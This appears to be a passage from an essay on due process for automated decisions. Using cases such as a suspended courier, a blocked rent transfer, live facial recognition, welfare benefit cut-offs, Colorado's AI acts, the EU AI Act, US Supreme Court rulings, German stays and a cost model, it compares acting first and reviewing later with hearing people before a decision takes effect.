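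The courier's suspension is a borderline case. At eleven at night, the platform has detected a second device and a score of 0.91. If a thief has the account, false orders could cost restaurants $40 an hour, or $320 by seven in the morning, which is a modest but imminent harm. A text message might settle who has the account, but the courier may be asleep, and a thief may have her phone. Withholding payouts would keep money from the thief, but restaurants would still cook the food. Blocking new deliveries overnight therefore seems defensible.

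Locking her out of the whole account goes too far, because the platform can protect the restaurants without blocking her access to her past earnings or the appeal form. The suspension also has no end date. By seven she is awake and can show a receipt for the new phone, so the platform can now use a slower measure. It could still suspend her if it had good evidence, but it could no longer use an emergency as the justification.

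A harder case comes from Sweden, where police have been allowed to use live facial recognition since 1 July 2026. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* gives one example of an urgent case as the risk that a person will leave the country. Suppose police learn at 19:30 that a robbery suspect plans to take the 20:10 train from Malmö to Copenhagen. The harm is imminent, but officers with a photograph might be able to watch the platform, or an official on call might approve the search within 20 minutes. The police should use one of these options if it would work, and can run the cameras at that station without approval until the train has left only if neither would.

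The result changes if the police knew about the train at noon and didn't ask for approval then, because their own delay caused the emergency. It also changes if they know only that he has relatives abroad, because a general risk of flight is a reason to look for him but doesn't justify acting before getting approval.

### Removing the appeal: Colorado's 2024 act

A law can also make urgency a reason to withhold an appeal, as Colorado's first act on AI decisions did when it was signed in May 2024 (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The act required a company whose high-risk system contributed substantially to an adverse decision about matters such as work, housing or health care to give its reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The company did not have to offer an appeal if doing so was "not in the best interest of the consumer",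 for instance because delay might endanger the person's life or safety.

Suppose a clinic's software refuses a caller with chest pain the appointment she wants and sends her an ambulance instead. The ambulance shouldn't wait while she appeals, but she could go to hospital first and contest the refusal the next day. An appeal delays a decision only if the decision has to wait for it, so an exception that removed the right to appeal urgent decisions would take away more than the danger requires.

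The exception also fits badly when the decision itself is the danger. If an insurer refuses a hospital stay, delay threatens the patient because the refusal stays in force. She needs a faster appeal, which health insurance law often provides. Having no appeal would leave her worse off. The legislature probably didn't intend that result, but the wording was loose, covering "any delay" that "might" pose a risk and giving danger to life as only one example of when an appeal could be against her interest. It was also unclear whether the exception removed the whole appeal or only the human review. A wrongly refused person would still have received reasons and a chance to correct her data, but possibly nobody would have had a duty to reconsider the refusal.

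Another part of the same act handled danger better. It left companies free to take immediate steps to protect anyone's life or physical safety, and to fight fraud by means other than facial recognition, but a company that relied on it had to show that its action qualified. The person affected could probably still have appealed, because a later appeal would rarely interfere with an immediate step. The exception for appeals was in a different section, and the act did not require a company using that exception to show that it qualified.

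Nobody tested the exception in practice, because Colorado replaced the act weeks before its start date of 30 June 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset AI Regulation* (2026) reports. The reasons concerned the act as a whole. Governor Jared Polis criticised its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), and industry pressure and a lawsuit by xAI followed. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that technology companies also warned of high costs and said that firms might avoid doing business in the state.

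### Excluding whole activities: Colorado's 2026 act

The replacement gives people a right to human review where this is commercially reasonable, and the section that creates the right contains no safety exception. Instead, the act takes whole activities out of its scope. Under the enacted text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a "consequential decision" does not include:

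- content moderation, search or advertising;
- activities relating to technologies for cybersecurity, spam filtering, system reliability or controls on money laundering and terrorist financing;
- activities relating to technologies for compliance with economic sanctions;
- activities relating to technologies for fraud prevention, including identity verification.

Nearly all of a person's rights under the act depend on that definition. If the bank's software blocks the rent transfer as suspected fraud, the act doesn't require the bank to explain the block, help the customer correct her data or review the case. The exclusion also has no time limit. The bank may have had good reason to act within a minute, but the act still requires none of these steps six weeks later, when the emergency is over.

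It is also unclear which decisions the 2026 act covers. Suppose a landlord's software marks a genuine payslip as forged and the landlord refuses the lease. Housing is one of the act's main subjects, but the landlord could describe the check as fraud prevention. Under the 2024 act, according to FindLaw's text, anti-fraud technology without facial recognition was exempt from the high-risk category only if it didn't make a consequential decision or contribute substantially to one. The new exclusion has no such condition. The 2026 act may not protect a self-employed courier at all, because it covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship.

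Colorado narrowed a safeguard on facial recognition before enacting its law on automated decisions. In March 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) proposed a fraud exclusion that applied to facial recognition only if its sole purpose was to confirm that someone is who she claims to be. The enacted act splits the proposed clause into several and keeps this limit only in the one on sanctions. A bank that compares a loan applicant's face with a gallery of suspected fraudsters would have been subject to the act under the draft, but the enacted text, read literally, excludes it. The change may be a drafting accident, but the applicant still loses her right to review.

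A more specific reason than cost or complexity to exclude fraud controls is that explanations can teach thieves how to avoid detection. But another provision of the act already lets a company withhold anything that would compromise the confidentiality or integrity of a fraud or security programme required by law, so the bank can keep its thresholds secret and still review the transfer. The reasonableness test would also have let the bank refuse reviews that cost far too much.

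The exclusion adds certainty. A bank that blocks thousands of transfers doesn't have to justify each refusal to review one, and thieves can't use the act to keep its staff busy. These are real benefits, but they hardly justify treating a customer who is about to miss her rent the same way as a thief. She may have rights under other laws, for example if the software discriminated against her. The Colorado General Assembly's bill, as introduced, expressly preserved such existing rights.

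The bill already contained the exclusions when a Senate committee heard it on 5 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists the state's technology association and the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado among the supporters. Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce each asked for amendments. Supporters backed the bill as a compromise, and some may not have liked the exclusions.

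### Approval within 24 hours: the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets police act first but makes them ask for approval soon afterwards. Article 5 generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a short list of serious purposes such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing an imminent threat to life. Police still can't use it to identify a shoplifter, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. Even for a permitted purpose, a member state has to pass its own law before its police may use the technology.

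Article 5(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, normally requires police to get approval from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding before they start. If urgency justifies it, they may start without approval, but they must apply for it without undue delay and within 24 hours. They must also explain why they couldn't apply earlier. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

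According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the 24 hours generally start when the cameras are running and the system makes its first comparison, and police should provide the system's logs to prove that they applied in time. After a refusal, police must also delete any database of faces built for the search. If they challenge the refusal, a trustee may keep the data until the dispute ends.

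The deadline covers only the application, and the guidelines leave the time limit for the answer to national law. If police apply after 23 hours and the authority takes three days to answer, an unapproved search could run for almost four days. A stricter rule would stop the search after a fixed period unless the authority had approved it.

Approval also does little to correct a mistaken identification. If the cameras in Malmö match the wrong man, the authority can approve the search as necessary and proportionate without considering whether he is the suspect. Other rules in the act are his main protections. Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on him based solely on the match, and in most cases two trained people must each confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. These checks could clear him within minutes, much faster than any appeal.

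A refusal may only partly help a passenger who was falsely matched. It stops the search, but officers may already have questioned him in front of other passengers. Deleting the data protects his privacy but can also destroy the record of the false match, which he would need for a complaint. The trustee could preserve that record, but the guidelines mention this option only for cases where the police contest the refusal. National law could extend it to people who complain.

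Sweden has adopted the procedure. According to *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, a summary by the Swedish parliament, a prosecutor or a court can grant the permit, and police must apply within 24 hours in urgent cases. The prosecutor's role may cause problems, because a prosecutor leading the search for a suspect would be a poor judge of whether the police should have waited. The European Commission points to a judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a public prosecutor involved in an investigation was not independent, and suggests that similar reasoning may apply here.

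Supporters of the Swedish law mainly cite violent crime. Justice Minister Gunnar Strömmer argued that police need effective tools against gangs, according to Proto Thema's *The Swedish government is promoting a bill to allow the police to* (2025). Biometric Update reports that gangland shootings killed 23 bystanders in three years. These deaths are a strong reason to let police search quickly for a gunman, but the figure doesn't show how often a judge would have been too slow. Opponents object to the searches themselves. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* recommends challenging authorisations in court and complaining to data protection authorities.

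A similar rule for banks would need changes, because banks make far more decisions. If a bank blocked 3,000 transfers a day and an outside official spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 500 hours a day. The bank's own staff could instead review only the blocked transfers that customers confirm they ordered, which would take 50 hours a day if customers confirmed a tenth of them. Each block could lapse 24 hours after the customer's confirmation unless an employee had reviewed the case and found a reason to keep it. Thieves would also send confirmations, so the employee would have to call the customer on a number that the bank had on file well before the transfer.

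## Whether the decision takes effect before the person is heard

A benefits agency pays a woman $900 towards her rent on the first of each month. On the 20th, its software flags her because a tax record shows wages she never reported. Under prior review, the agency asks her about the wages and keeps paying until it has considered her answer. Under later review, it stops the next payment and hears her afterwards. If the record belongs to someone else with the same name, later review costs her that money towards her rent. If the wages are hers, prior review costs the agency at least $900 that it probably won't get back.

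The agency also has options between stopping the payment before it hears her and waiting until after a full hearing. It could give her ten days to reply in writing before the payment stops and hold a full hearing later. It could stop the payment but restore it as soon as she objects (a stay). It could also withhold only the part of the benefit that the wages would affect, or delay the payment for a week while someone checks the record.

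US courts have spent decades deciding which of these arrangements the Constitution requires. The guarantee of due process binds public bodies, not companies, so the suspended courier couldn't invoke it against her platform. But the judges' reasons for insisting on an early hearing, or accepting a late one, make sense for companies too.

### Welfare and disability benefits

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents who had lost or were about to lose their welfare payments. When they sued, the city could stop payments without prior notice or a hearing. It then introduced a procedure in which a caseworker discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that payments should stop, the recipient got a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review. The recipient could submit a written statement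 but couldn't appear in person. If the official confirmed the decision, payments stopped at once. The recipient could have a full hearing before an independent state officer only after that, and those who won received back pay. State rules called for a hearing within 10 working days and a decision within another 12, but it emerged in court that officials didn't keep to these limits.

The Court held that the city had to hear recipients in person before it stopped their payments. Its main reason was that ending aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court thought this risk set welfare recipients apart from dismissed public employees, blacklisted contractors and almost everyone else who loses a government entitlement. Someone looking for food and shelter is also less able to challenge the decision.

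The city had argued that hearings before termination were costly because they take staff time and people found ineligible can rarely repay the benefits they received in the meantime. Most recipients accept a termination without a challenge, so ending benefits first also means fewer hearings. The Court acknowledged these costs but said the city could reduce them by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well. It added that the state has an interest in paying the people who qualify.

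The early hearing could be modest. The recipient needed notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question adverse witnesses, and a decision-maker who had taken no part in the original decision. She could bring a lawyer, but the city didn't have to provide one. The Court considered written statements inadequate because many recipients couldn't write effectively, and because someone writing in advance can't respond to the points that turn out to matter. The city didn't have to hold two hearings, since it could keep paying until the full hearing.

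Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to go on paying people it believed were cheating. He expected agencies to respond by investigating applicants for longer before approving them. If they did, the rule would protect current recipients but make new applicants wait longer for benefits. That delay is a serious harm, and a count of hearings would not include it. Black also complained that the majority had weighed interests without a fixed rule, so nobody could predict the next result.

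The next important result went the other way. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces the Court's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, about a man who had received disability benefits since 1968 for anxiety and a back condition. In 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that he no longer seemed disabled, gave its reasons, and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits ended that summer. He could have had a hearing afterward, but he sued for the right to one before his benefits ended.

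The Court decided against him by weighing three factors, which US courts still use:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that those safeguards would take.

On the first factor, the Court reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on financial need. Eldridge might have savings or a working spouse, and if he became poor enough he could apply for welfare. On the second, the decision depended mostly on medical reports, and doctors can explain their findings well in writing. Recipients could also see their whole file and respond to the agency's tentative reasons before their benefits stopped. On the third, the Court expected most people to demand a prior hearing if payments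 continued until it took place, and the money might have to come from funds for other disabled people.

The first step is the least convincing. The government admitted that a final decision after a hearing took more than a year, and a person who is too disabled to work can't take a job in the meantime. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that his family had to share one bed after creditors took their furniture. The majority had accepted, when deciding whether it could hear the case, that back pay might not make up for such losses. But it based the procedure on the likely situation of disability recipients in general, which has the same weakness as grading harm by type of decision.

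The second step is more convincing, and it is useful for automated decisions. A recipient who sees the file and a draft of the reasons can correct many errors without a hearing, but a person who receives only a score can't. An organisation that relies on *Mathews* to postpone the hearing should therefore also disclose the file and draft reasons early, because that disclosure made the postponement acceptable.

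### Acting first

Sometimes the authority gives no chance to reply. On 2 October 1906, Chicago health inspectors went to a cold-storage warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they called putrid and planned to destroy. The company replied that the poultry was wholesome and would keep for three months, long enough for a hearing. The inspectors then blocked all deliveries to and from the warehouse until it gave in.

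In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the city could seize and destroy food that was unfit to eat without hearing the owner first, because people might otherwise eat it. But the inspectors' opinion didn't bind the owner, who could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to satisfy a jury that the food had been unfit. The Court also remarked that it seemed arbitrary and indefensible for the city to block the company's whole business.

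The company had two good arguments. Frozen poultry in a locked warehouse posed no immediate danger, so the city could have sealed the barrels and held a quick hearing. And once the inspectors had destroyed the barrels, the owner would have no evidence to show a jury. Placing the burden of proof on the officials partly answers the second argument, since missing evidence should count against the side that has to prove its case. Keeping a sample would have answered it better. A platform that suspends a courier's account before hearing the courier can similarly preserve evidence by keeping a copy of the inputs, the score and the model version that produced it.

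Money also compensates fairly well for the loss of poultry, which has a market price. It compensates less well for the loss of a driving licence, as the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979). Massachusetts suspended drivers' licences for 90 days if they refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. Donald Montrym refused the test after a collision in May 1976. He changed his mind after talking to his lawyer, but the police wouldn't give him the test. A criminal court dismissed the drunk-driving charge, apparently for that reason, but the state still suspended his licence.

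The Court upheld the law five to four. The officer who saw the driver refuse the test reported it under oath, at risk of criminal penalties for lying, and a second witness and the police chief endorsed the report. The majority said that when a prompt later hearing is available, the earlier procedure generally has to provide only "a reasonably reliable basis" for the facts behind the action. A driver could hand in his licence and see a hearing officer the same day, according to the copy of the opinion on FindLaw. The majority also feared that a right to a prior hearing would encourage drunk drivers to refuse the test and then use the hearing to delay losing their licences.

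Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the four dissenters in *MacKey v. Montrym*, objected that drivers lost their licences on a police officer's version of events before they could give their own. The state suspended Montrym's licence 23 days after his arrest, so it had plenty of time to hear his side first. The majority's concern about delaying tactics is stronger than its argument about getting drunk drivers off the road quickly, but the state could have dealt with such tactics by setting a fixed hearing date within those three weeks.

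The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) applied similar reasoning to a person's job. In December 1986, a grand jury, citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a criminal trial, indicted the president of an Iowa bank for making false statements to the agency that insures bank deposits. The agency suspended him the following month without a hearing. Four days after receiving the order, he requested a hearing, which the agency scheduled for 19 days later. By law, the agency had 30 days to hold the hearing and 60 more to decide, so he could have waited 90 days for an answer.

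The Court unanimously found this acceptable. In limited cases, an important public interest and "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless" may together justify acting before a hearing, and the grand jury had supplied that assurance. A court should judge whether the later decision comes soon enough by considering how much the delay hurts the person, why the government needs the time and how likely the first decision was to be wrong. The Court added that a suspended banker may not want too quick a decision, because officials who are still unsure will probably leave the suspension in place.

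### What a later hearing has to provide

The wait for a hearing has to be short compared with the loss, so these cases don't set a fixed number of days. In *Mallen*, the Court accepted a possible wait of 90 days, but it had objected to a much shorter suspension in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a test found drugs in his horse. The state could suspend him before a hearing, but he was as likely as not to serve all 15 days before the state had to prove anything. A hearing held after the penalty has ended can clear a person's name but can't give back the days. A platform that suspends a courier for a week and answers appeals in ten days therefore fails this test.

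Before it acts, the organisation also needs some assurance that the action is justified. In *Mallen* that assurance came from a separate body, and in *Mackey* from a trained witness who could be prosecuted for lying. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a university suspended one of its police officers without pay after his arrest. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the arrest and formal charges had already shown reasonable grounds for the suspension, which is all a prior hearing would have had to establish. Prosecutors dropped the charges within a week, but the university kept him suspended, and the Court left a lower court to decide whether his later hearing had come soon enough.

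A fraud score of 0.91 doesn't provide the same assurance. It comes from the organisation that wants to act, nobody swears to it, and it usually combines facts that no person has observed. It could come closer if outsiders had tested how often accounts above the threshold belong to thieves. If they found that 70 of every 100 did, that would perhaps justify blocking new deliveries for a night, but the other 30 would belong to honest couriers who needed an answer by the morning. An employee could add some assurance by checking the device log, where they might notice that both phones had the same number.

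In Chicago, the officials had the burden of proving that the food was bad. An organisation that has already acted may instead treat its decision as correct until the person disproves it. She then has a harder case to make, in addition to the loss she suffers while waiting for the hearing. It is fairer if the side that chose to act first has to bring evidence to the hearing that its decision was right.

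### Freezing money by surprise

European judges reached similar conclusions in a case about terrorism sanctions. In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody warned him beforehand, because a guilty person could have used the time to empty his accounts.

The EU's Court of Justice accepted this reason in its first *Kadi* judgment, in September 2008. Authorities may impose a first freeze without notice or a hearing, but they must give the person their reasons at the same time or as soon as possible afterwards, so that the person can answer them and go to court. Almost seven years after freezing Kadi's money, the Council still hadn't told him what the evidence was. The court annulled the freeze as far as it concerned Kadi, but left it in force for up to three months so that the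 EU could correct its procedure. An immediate annulment would have let him move the money before anyone had established whether the suspicion was true.

The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, received his comments and kept him on the list. In the second judgment, in July 2013, the court held that at least one of the reasons must have a sufficiently solid factual basis and that the authorities, not Kadi, had to prove it. None of the reasons met that standard. By then the UN had taken him off its list, after about eleven years during which he couldn't freely use his money.

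Banks and platforms could apply the distinction in the first judgment. Surprise is useful only until the freeze takes effect, so it can justify silence for hours but not for years. In 2013, the court accordingly required the authorities to disclose their evidence and hear the person before any later decision to keep his name on the list. Similarly, once a bank has blocked a transfer, it can no longer argue that telling the customer would allow the money to be moved, though it may still have reasons not to reveal how its model works.

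Kadi's case also shows how slow later review can be. He eventually received reasons, a chance to comment and a court that examined the evidence, but he still waited more than a decade for a final answer. A deadline for that answer, or an end date for the freeze, would have helped him more than another exchange of letters.

### An automated suspension and the repeated error

The *Mathews* factors fairly clearly favor hearing the woman whose benefit depends on a tax record before the agency stops paying her. Her interest is strong, because the benefit is only for people with little money and she needs the $900 for rent. The risk of error is considerable if the software matches people by name alone, and one question about her employer might settle the matter. To hear people first, the agency would have to send a message, use perhaps ten minutes of an employee's time, and keep paying some people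 who really did hide wages in the meantime. Under *Goldberg*, a US agency would in any case have to hear her before stopping a welfare payment, whatever software it used.

The answer would change if 400 recipients all switched their bank details on the same day to accounts opened a week earlier. If thieves had stolen their logins, paying first would send the money to the thieves and leave the recipients with nothing. The agency should hold those payments and call the recipients, who would probably be grateful.

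An objection to using the factors here is that they come from disputes over one person's case, while software repeats the same error across many cases. Suppose an update makes the program read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The agency suspends 5,000 people that month, 3,000 of them because of the wrong date. An official who multiplies the cost of a hearing, say $200, by 5,000 gets $1 million and concludes that prior hearings are too expensive. But this treats the 3,000 errors as unrelated. The first careful hearing could uncover the mistake behind all of them, for $200 and an afternoon of a programmer's time.

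Later review is also slow to correct such an error. If the agency can hear 100 appeals a week and all 3,000 people appeal, the last of them waits 30 weeks. An agency that normally decided appeals within two weeks would fail to do so in the month when most of its suspensions were wrong. A court that had approved later review because it was prompt would have relied on the average wait in ordinary months.

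Supporters of the *Mathews* test can reply that its second factor already allows a judge to count all 3,000 corrections as a benefit of one hearing. That factor covers the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of further safeguards, and its wording doesn't limit that value to the person who sued. The Court also focused on "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and an error that causes 60% of suspensions is not a rare exception.

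The reply is right about the test, but the result depends on which cases a judge groups together. If the program mishandled only people with two surnames, it might wrongly suspend 40 of the 5,000, or 0.8%. The risk looks negligible across all suspensions, but it might be close to certain for flagged people with two surnames. The parties in *Mathews* similarly disputed the reversal rate, with figures ranging from 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions to 3.3% overall. The Court treated the figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because recipients could add new evidence at any stage, so a reversal didn't prove that the agency had misread the original file.

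A judge hearing one claimant may also have no way of knowing about the other 39, and the agency is better placed to find out. In *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, a comparison of eleven legal systems, De Bellis reports that Dutch taxpayers must ask the tax authority to reconsider before they go to court, and that legal scholars see this stage as a key way to catch errors in automated decisions early. Reconsideration works only if somebody compares the objections, because an employee who corrects one surname and closes the file helps only one person.

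### Stays in German administrative law

A stay changes which side suffers from delay. While it lasts, the authority has the reason to hurry.

In Germany, an objection or a lawsuit against a burdensome decision normally suspends its effects under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure (VwGO). Suppose a licensing office revokes a taxi driver's permit based on a count of passenger complaints made by the city's software. If he objects in time, generally within a month, he can keep driving while the office and, if necessary, a court consider his case.

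The suspension doesn't apply to taxes and public charges, to police orders that can't wait, or where another statute removes it. In other cases, the authority may order immediate enforcement if the public interest or someone's overriding private interest requires it. The authority normally has to explain in writing why this particular decision can't wait, unless it is taking an emergency measure against a danger to life, health or property.

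The driver can then ask a court to restore the suspension of the decision, even before he files a lawsuit. The judges weigh his interest in driving against the interest in stopping him, and take a first look at who is likely to win. In an urgent case, the presiding judge can decide alone. If the authority has already enforced its decision, the court can order it to reverse the enforcement. The driver would have a good chance of driving for another few months if the complaints were about late arrivals, but probably not if they were about drinking.

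The authority therefore has to claim urgency openly for a specific decision and give reasons that a judge can check. This is better than a general exemption for urgent matters. It also addresses the concern in *Mackey* about people who object only to gain time, because the authority can order immediate enforcement against them.

However, a stay does little for someone who has been refused something. If the city had turned down the driver's first application, suspending the refusal wouldn't give him a permit. He would have to ask for an interim order under section 123 of the same code and show that he probably has a right to the permit and can't wait for it. A stay also doesn't help a person who never opens the letter, because she doesn't object and the decision takes effect.

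The exceptions also cover some decisions that hurt people quickly. De Bellis describes a hypothetical taxpayer who gets a demand for more tax and a fraud penalty from a data-mining program, without reasons, although his income and tax were the same the year before. In Germany he must object to the tax office before he can sue, but objecting doesn't postpone the payment. He has to apply separately for a postponement, which the office should grant if there are serious doubts about the demand or if paying would cause undue hardship. German social law likewise removes the automatic stay when an office withdraws basic income support from a jobseeker. She is in much the same position as the recipients in *Goldberg* and has to ask a court for a stay before her rent is due.

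### Colorado's draft rule on stays

The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft rules would extend stays to decisions made by companies. Under the draft, an adverse outcome "must be stayed" while the company corrects wrong personal data and while a person reviews the decision, in both cases "where possible".

Wrong data are a sensible reason for a stay, because the company can often check them quickly. Under the draft, if the company got the data from someone else and has no documents to support them, the person's own statement is enough to establish that they are wrong. The person can then have the company repeat the decision with the corrected data.

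But the draft has only the words "where possible" in place of most of section 80. It doesn't define them, require reasons for refusing a stay or send the dispute to a judge. A landlord can clearly let a tenant stay in her flat for another 45 days, at little cost, while someone reviews the decision not to renew her lease. He can also keep a flat empty for an applicant he has refused, but he'd lose rent every day and another family might need the flat. It's unclear whether "possible" includes this second kind of stay, and the company would be the first to decide. A simple improvement would have been to require specific reasons for refusing a stay, as the draft already does for refusing a review.

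The draft also lets a company wait up to 30 days after a decision before notifying the person. The notice must include any date on which the outcome takes effect, such as the day an energy subsidy ends or a bank sends a card debt to collectors. A stay is most useful for decisions with such a date, if the person hears of them in time. But the draft sets no minimum interval between the notice and that date, so someone whose payments are reduced could find out after the first smaller payment has arrived.

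### Holds, partial restrictions and expiry

A short hold can sometimes replace a refusal. Since October 2024, UK rules have allowed banks to delay certain domestic payments in sterling when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the customer into paying. Banks previously had to make or refuse such a payment by the end of the next business day. They can now wait until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, but no longer than they need to contact the customer or someone else who can help, such as the police.

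Suppose that on Monday a tenant orders a £1,200 payment to a landlord she has never paid before, and the bank's software flags the landlord's account. If the bank finds reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of Tuesday, it can hold the payment until the end of Friday. It must normally tell her by the end of Tuesday that it is holding the money, why, and what she can do to help it decide. She might send the lease, or admit that she hasn't seen the flat. The bank must also cover any interest or late-payment charges the delay causes her, which gives it a reason to decide sooner.

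This is close to prior review, because the money stays in the tenant's account and the bank hears her before it makes a final decision. But the landlord may still give the flat to someone who paid on Tuesday, and compensation for charges doesn't cover that loss. Four business days can span a weekend, so an order placed on Thursday may wait until the following Wednesday. When the hold ends, the bank can still refuse to pay if it has a lawful reason.

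A partial restriction limits the size of the loss instead of its duration. Even the EU's sanctions on people in Kadi's position came to include exceptions that let national authorities release money for food, rent and medicine. A benefits agency could do something similar without requiring an application. If the unreported wages would reduce the woman's benefit from $900 to $700, the agency could hold back $200 and pay the rest while it checks. She might still have trouble with her rent, but she would need to find $200 by the first of the month instead of $900.

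An expiry date protects people who don't appeal. If the agency's hold lapses after ten days unless an employee confirms it, a recipient who never opened the letter still gets her money. The agency has to act rather than the recipient, and it has the file, the staff and the software to do so. It may be tempted to renew every hold automatically, so a renewal should require a reason specific to the case and, preferably, a different employee.

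Mild measures can also be overused. A bank that would refuse 100 payments a day might be willing to hold 1,000, because a hold seems harmless and the payment usually goes through in the end. If 950 of the held payments are genuine, 950 people a day have to explain themselves to their bank, and some will miss a deadline. A bank should therefore count its holds as well as its refusals, and raise the threshold for a hold if nearly all the held payments are genuine.

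## Calculating the cost of acting first and the cost of waiting

An online marketplace uses software to flag sellers who may be taking money for goods they never send. It could have an employee check each flagged seller before suspending anyone, or it could suspend them all and check only those who appeal. A small model with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on:

- *p* is the share of flagged sellers who really are fraudulent (0.5);
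- *H* is the harm a fraudulent seller does per day of trading ($100);
- *h* is the harm an honest seller suffers per day of suspension ($20);
- *T* is the number of days a review takes (10);
- *D* is the number of days a wrongful suspension lasts if nobody corrects it (100);
- *r* is the share of wrongly suspended sellers who appeal and get the suspension lifted (0.08).

Suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes. Under prior review, honest sellers lose nothing and fraudulent ones trade for another *T* days. The average cost per flagged seller is

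*pHT* = 0.5 × $100 × 10 = $500.

Under later review, the fraud stops at once. Honest sellers lose *h* a day, for *T* days if they appeal successfully and for *D* days if they don't. The average cost is

(1 − *p*)*h*[*rT* + (1 − *r*)*D*] = 0.5 × $20 × (0.8 + 92) = $928.

Acting first does almost twice as much harm as waiting, even though a day of fraud costs five times as much as a day of wrongful suspension. If every wronged seller appealed, acting first and reviewing later would cost only $100. The two procedures cost the same when about 56% of wronged sellers appeal.

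If every error gets corrected, *T* cancels from the comparison, because both costs are proportional to it. The marketplace should then act first whenever *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, however long a review takes. But when few people appeal, most of the cost of later review comes from errors that nobody corrects. These account for $920 of the $928, and sellers waiting for an answer account for only $8. Cutting the review time to two days therefore lowers the cost of later review only to about $922, while the cost of prior review falls from $500 to $100. A marketplace that can check sellers quickly thus has less reason to suspend them first. With two-day reviews, acting first is the better choice only if at least 92% of wronged sellers appeal.

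The marketplace could also suspend flagged sellers at once and then check every case, whether or not the seller appeals.

| Situation | Check before suspending | Suspend, check only appeals (*r* = 0.08) | Suspend, then check everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5, *T* = 10 | $500 | $928 | $100 |
| *p* = 0.9, *T* = 10 | $900 | $186 | $20 |
| *p* = 0.5, *T* = 2 | $100 | $922 | $20 |
| *p* = 0.1, *T* = 10 | $100 | $1,670 | $180 |

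Checking everyone afterwards is cheapest in the first three rows. In the last, nine of every ten flagged sellers are honest, so the marketplace should check each seller before suspending them. With these values of *H* and *h*, that is true whenever fewer than one in six flagged sellers is fraudulent. If the marketplace checks only appeals, suspending first beats checking first only if at least 65% of flagged sellers are fraudulent.

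Mental health law in England has a procedure of this kind, which gives some patients detained in hospital a tribunal hearing without their asking for one. According to Mental Health Law Online's *Mandatory and discretionary references*, someone else can, and in some cases must, refer a patient's case to the tribunal if the patient doesn't apply. In Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2025), one MP defended automatic referral, arguing that some patients are unable to fill in the paperwork. The same is true of many people who lose a benefit or an account.

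### Finding out how often the software is right

A marketplace can estimate *p* by thoroughly investigating a random sample of suspensions, a method that *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests for measuring errors in yes-or-no decisions. It can't estimate *p* from its appeals, because sellers who appeal may differ from those who don't.

The United States has done this for unemployment benefits for decades. Trained investigators sample payments and denials and reconstruct each claim from facts they have verified, according to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. They can find a wrong denial even if the worker never appealed. NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) reports that in 2020 the national average share of wrong denials was between 10% and 18%,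 depending on the reason for the denial. For denials on financial grounds it reached 45% in New Mexico, while the lowest state figures were 1% or less. These aren't error rates for software, but they show how far one state's rate can be from the national average. With the marketplace's other numbers, a system could act first and wait for appeals if its error rate matched the national average, but not if it matched New Mexico's.

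An estimate can also go out of date while the software stays the same. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which estimate each home's value for tax purposes. The county had long valued cheap homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones. In the southern suburbs, prices then rose much faster in the cheapest neighbourhoods, which reduced the relative over-assessment of cheap homes by nearly a fifth before the county had changed any valuations. When the county introduced a machine-learning model in these suburbs in 2023, prices had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, and the new valuations were too high in those neighbourhoods. In a marketplace where fraudsters change their methods every few months, *p* is likely to change too.

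### Staff, mistakes and sudden losses

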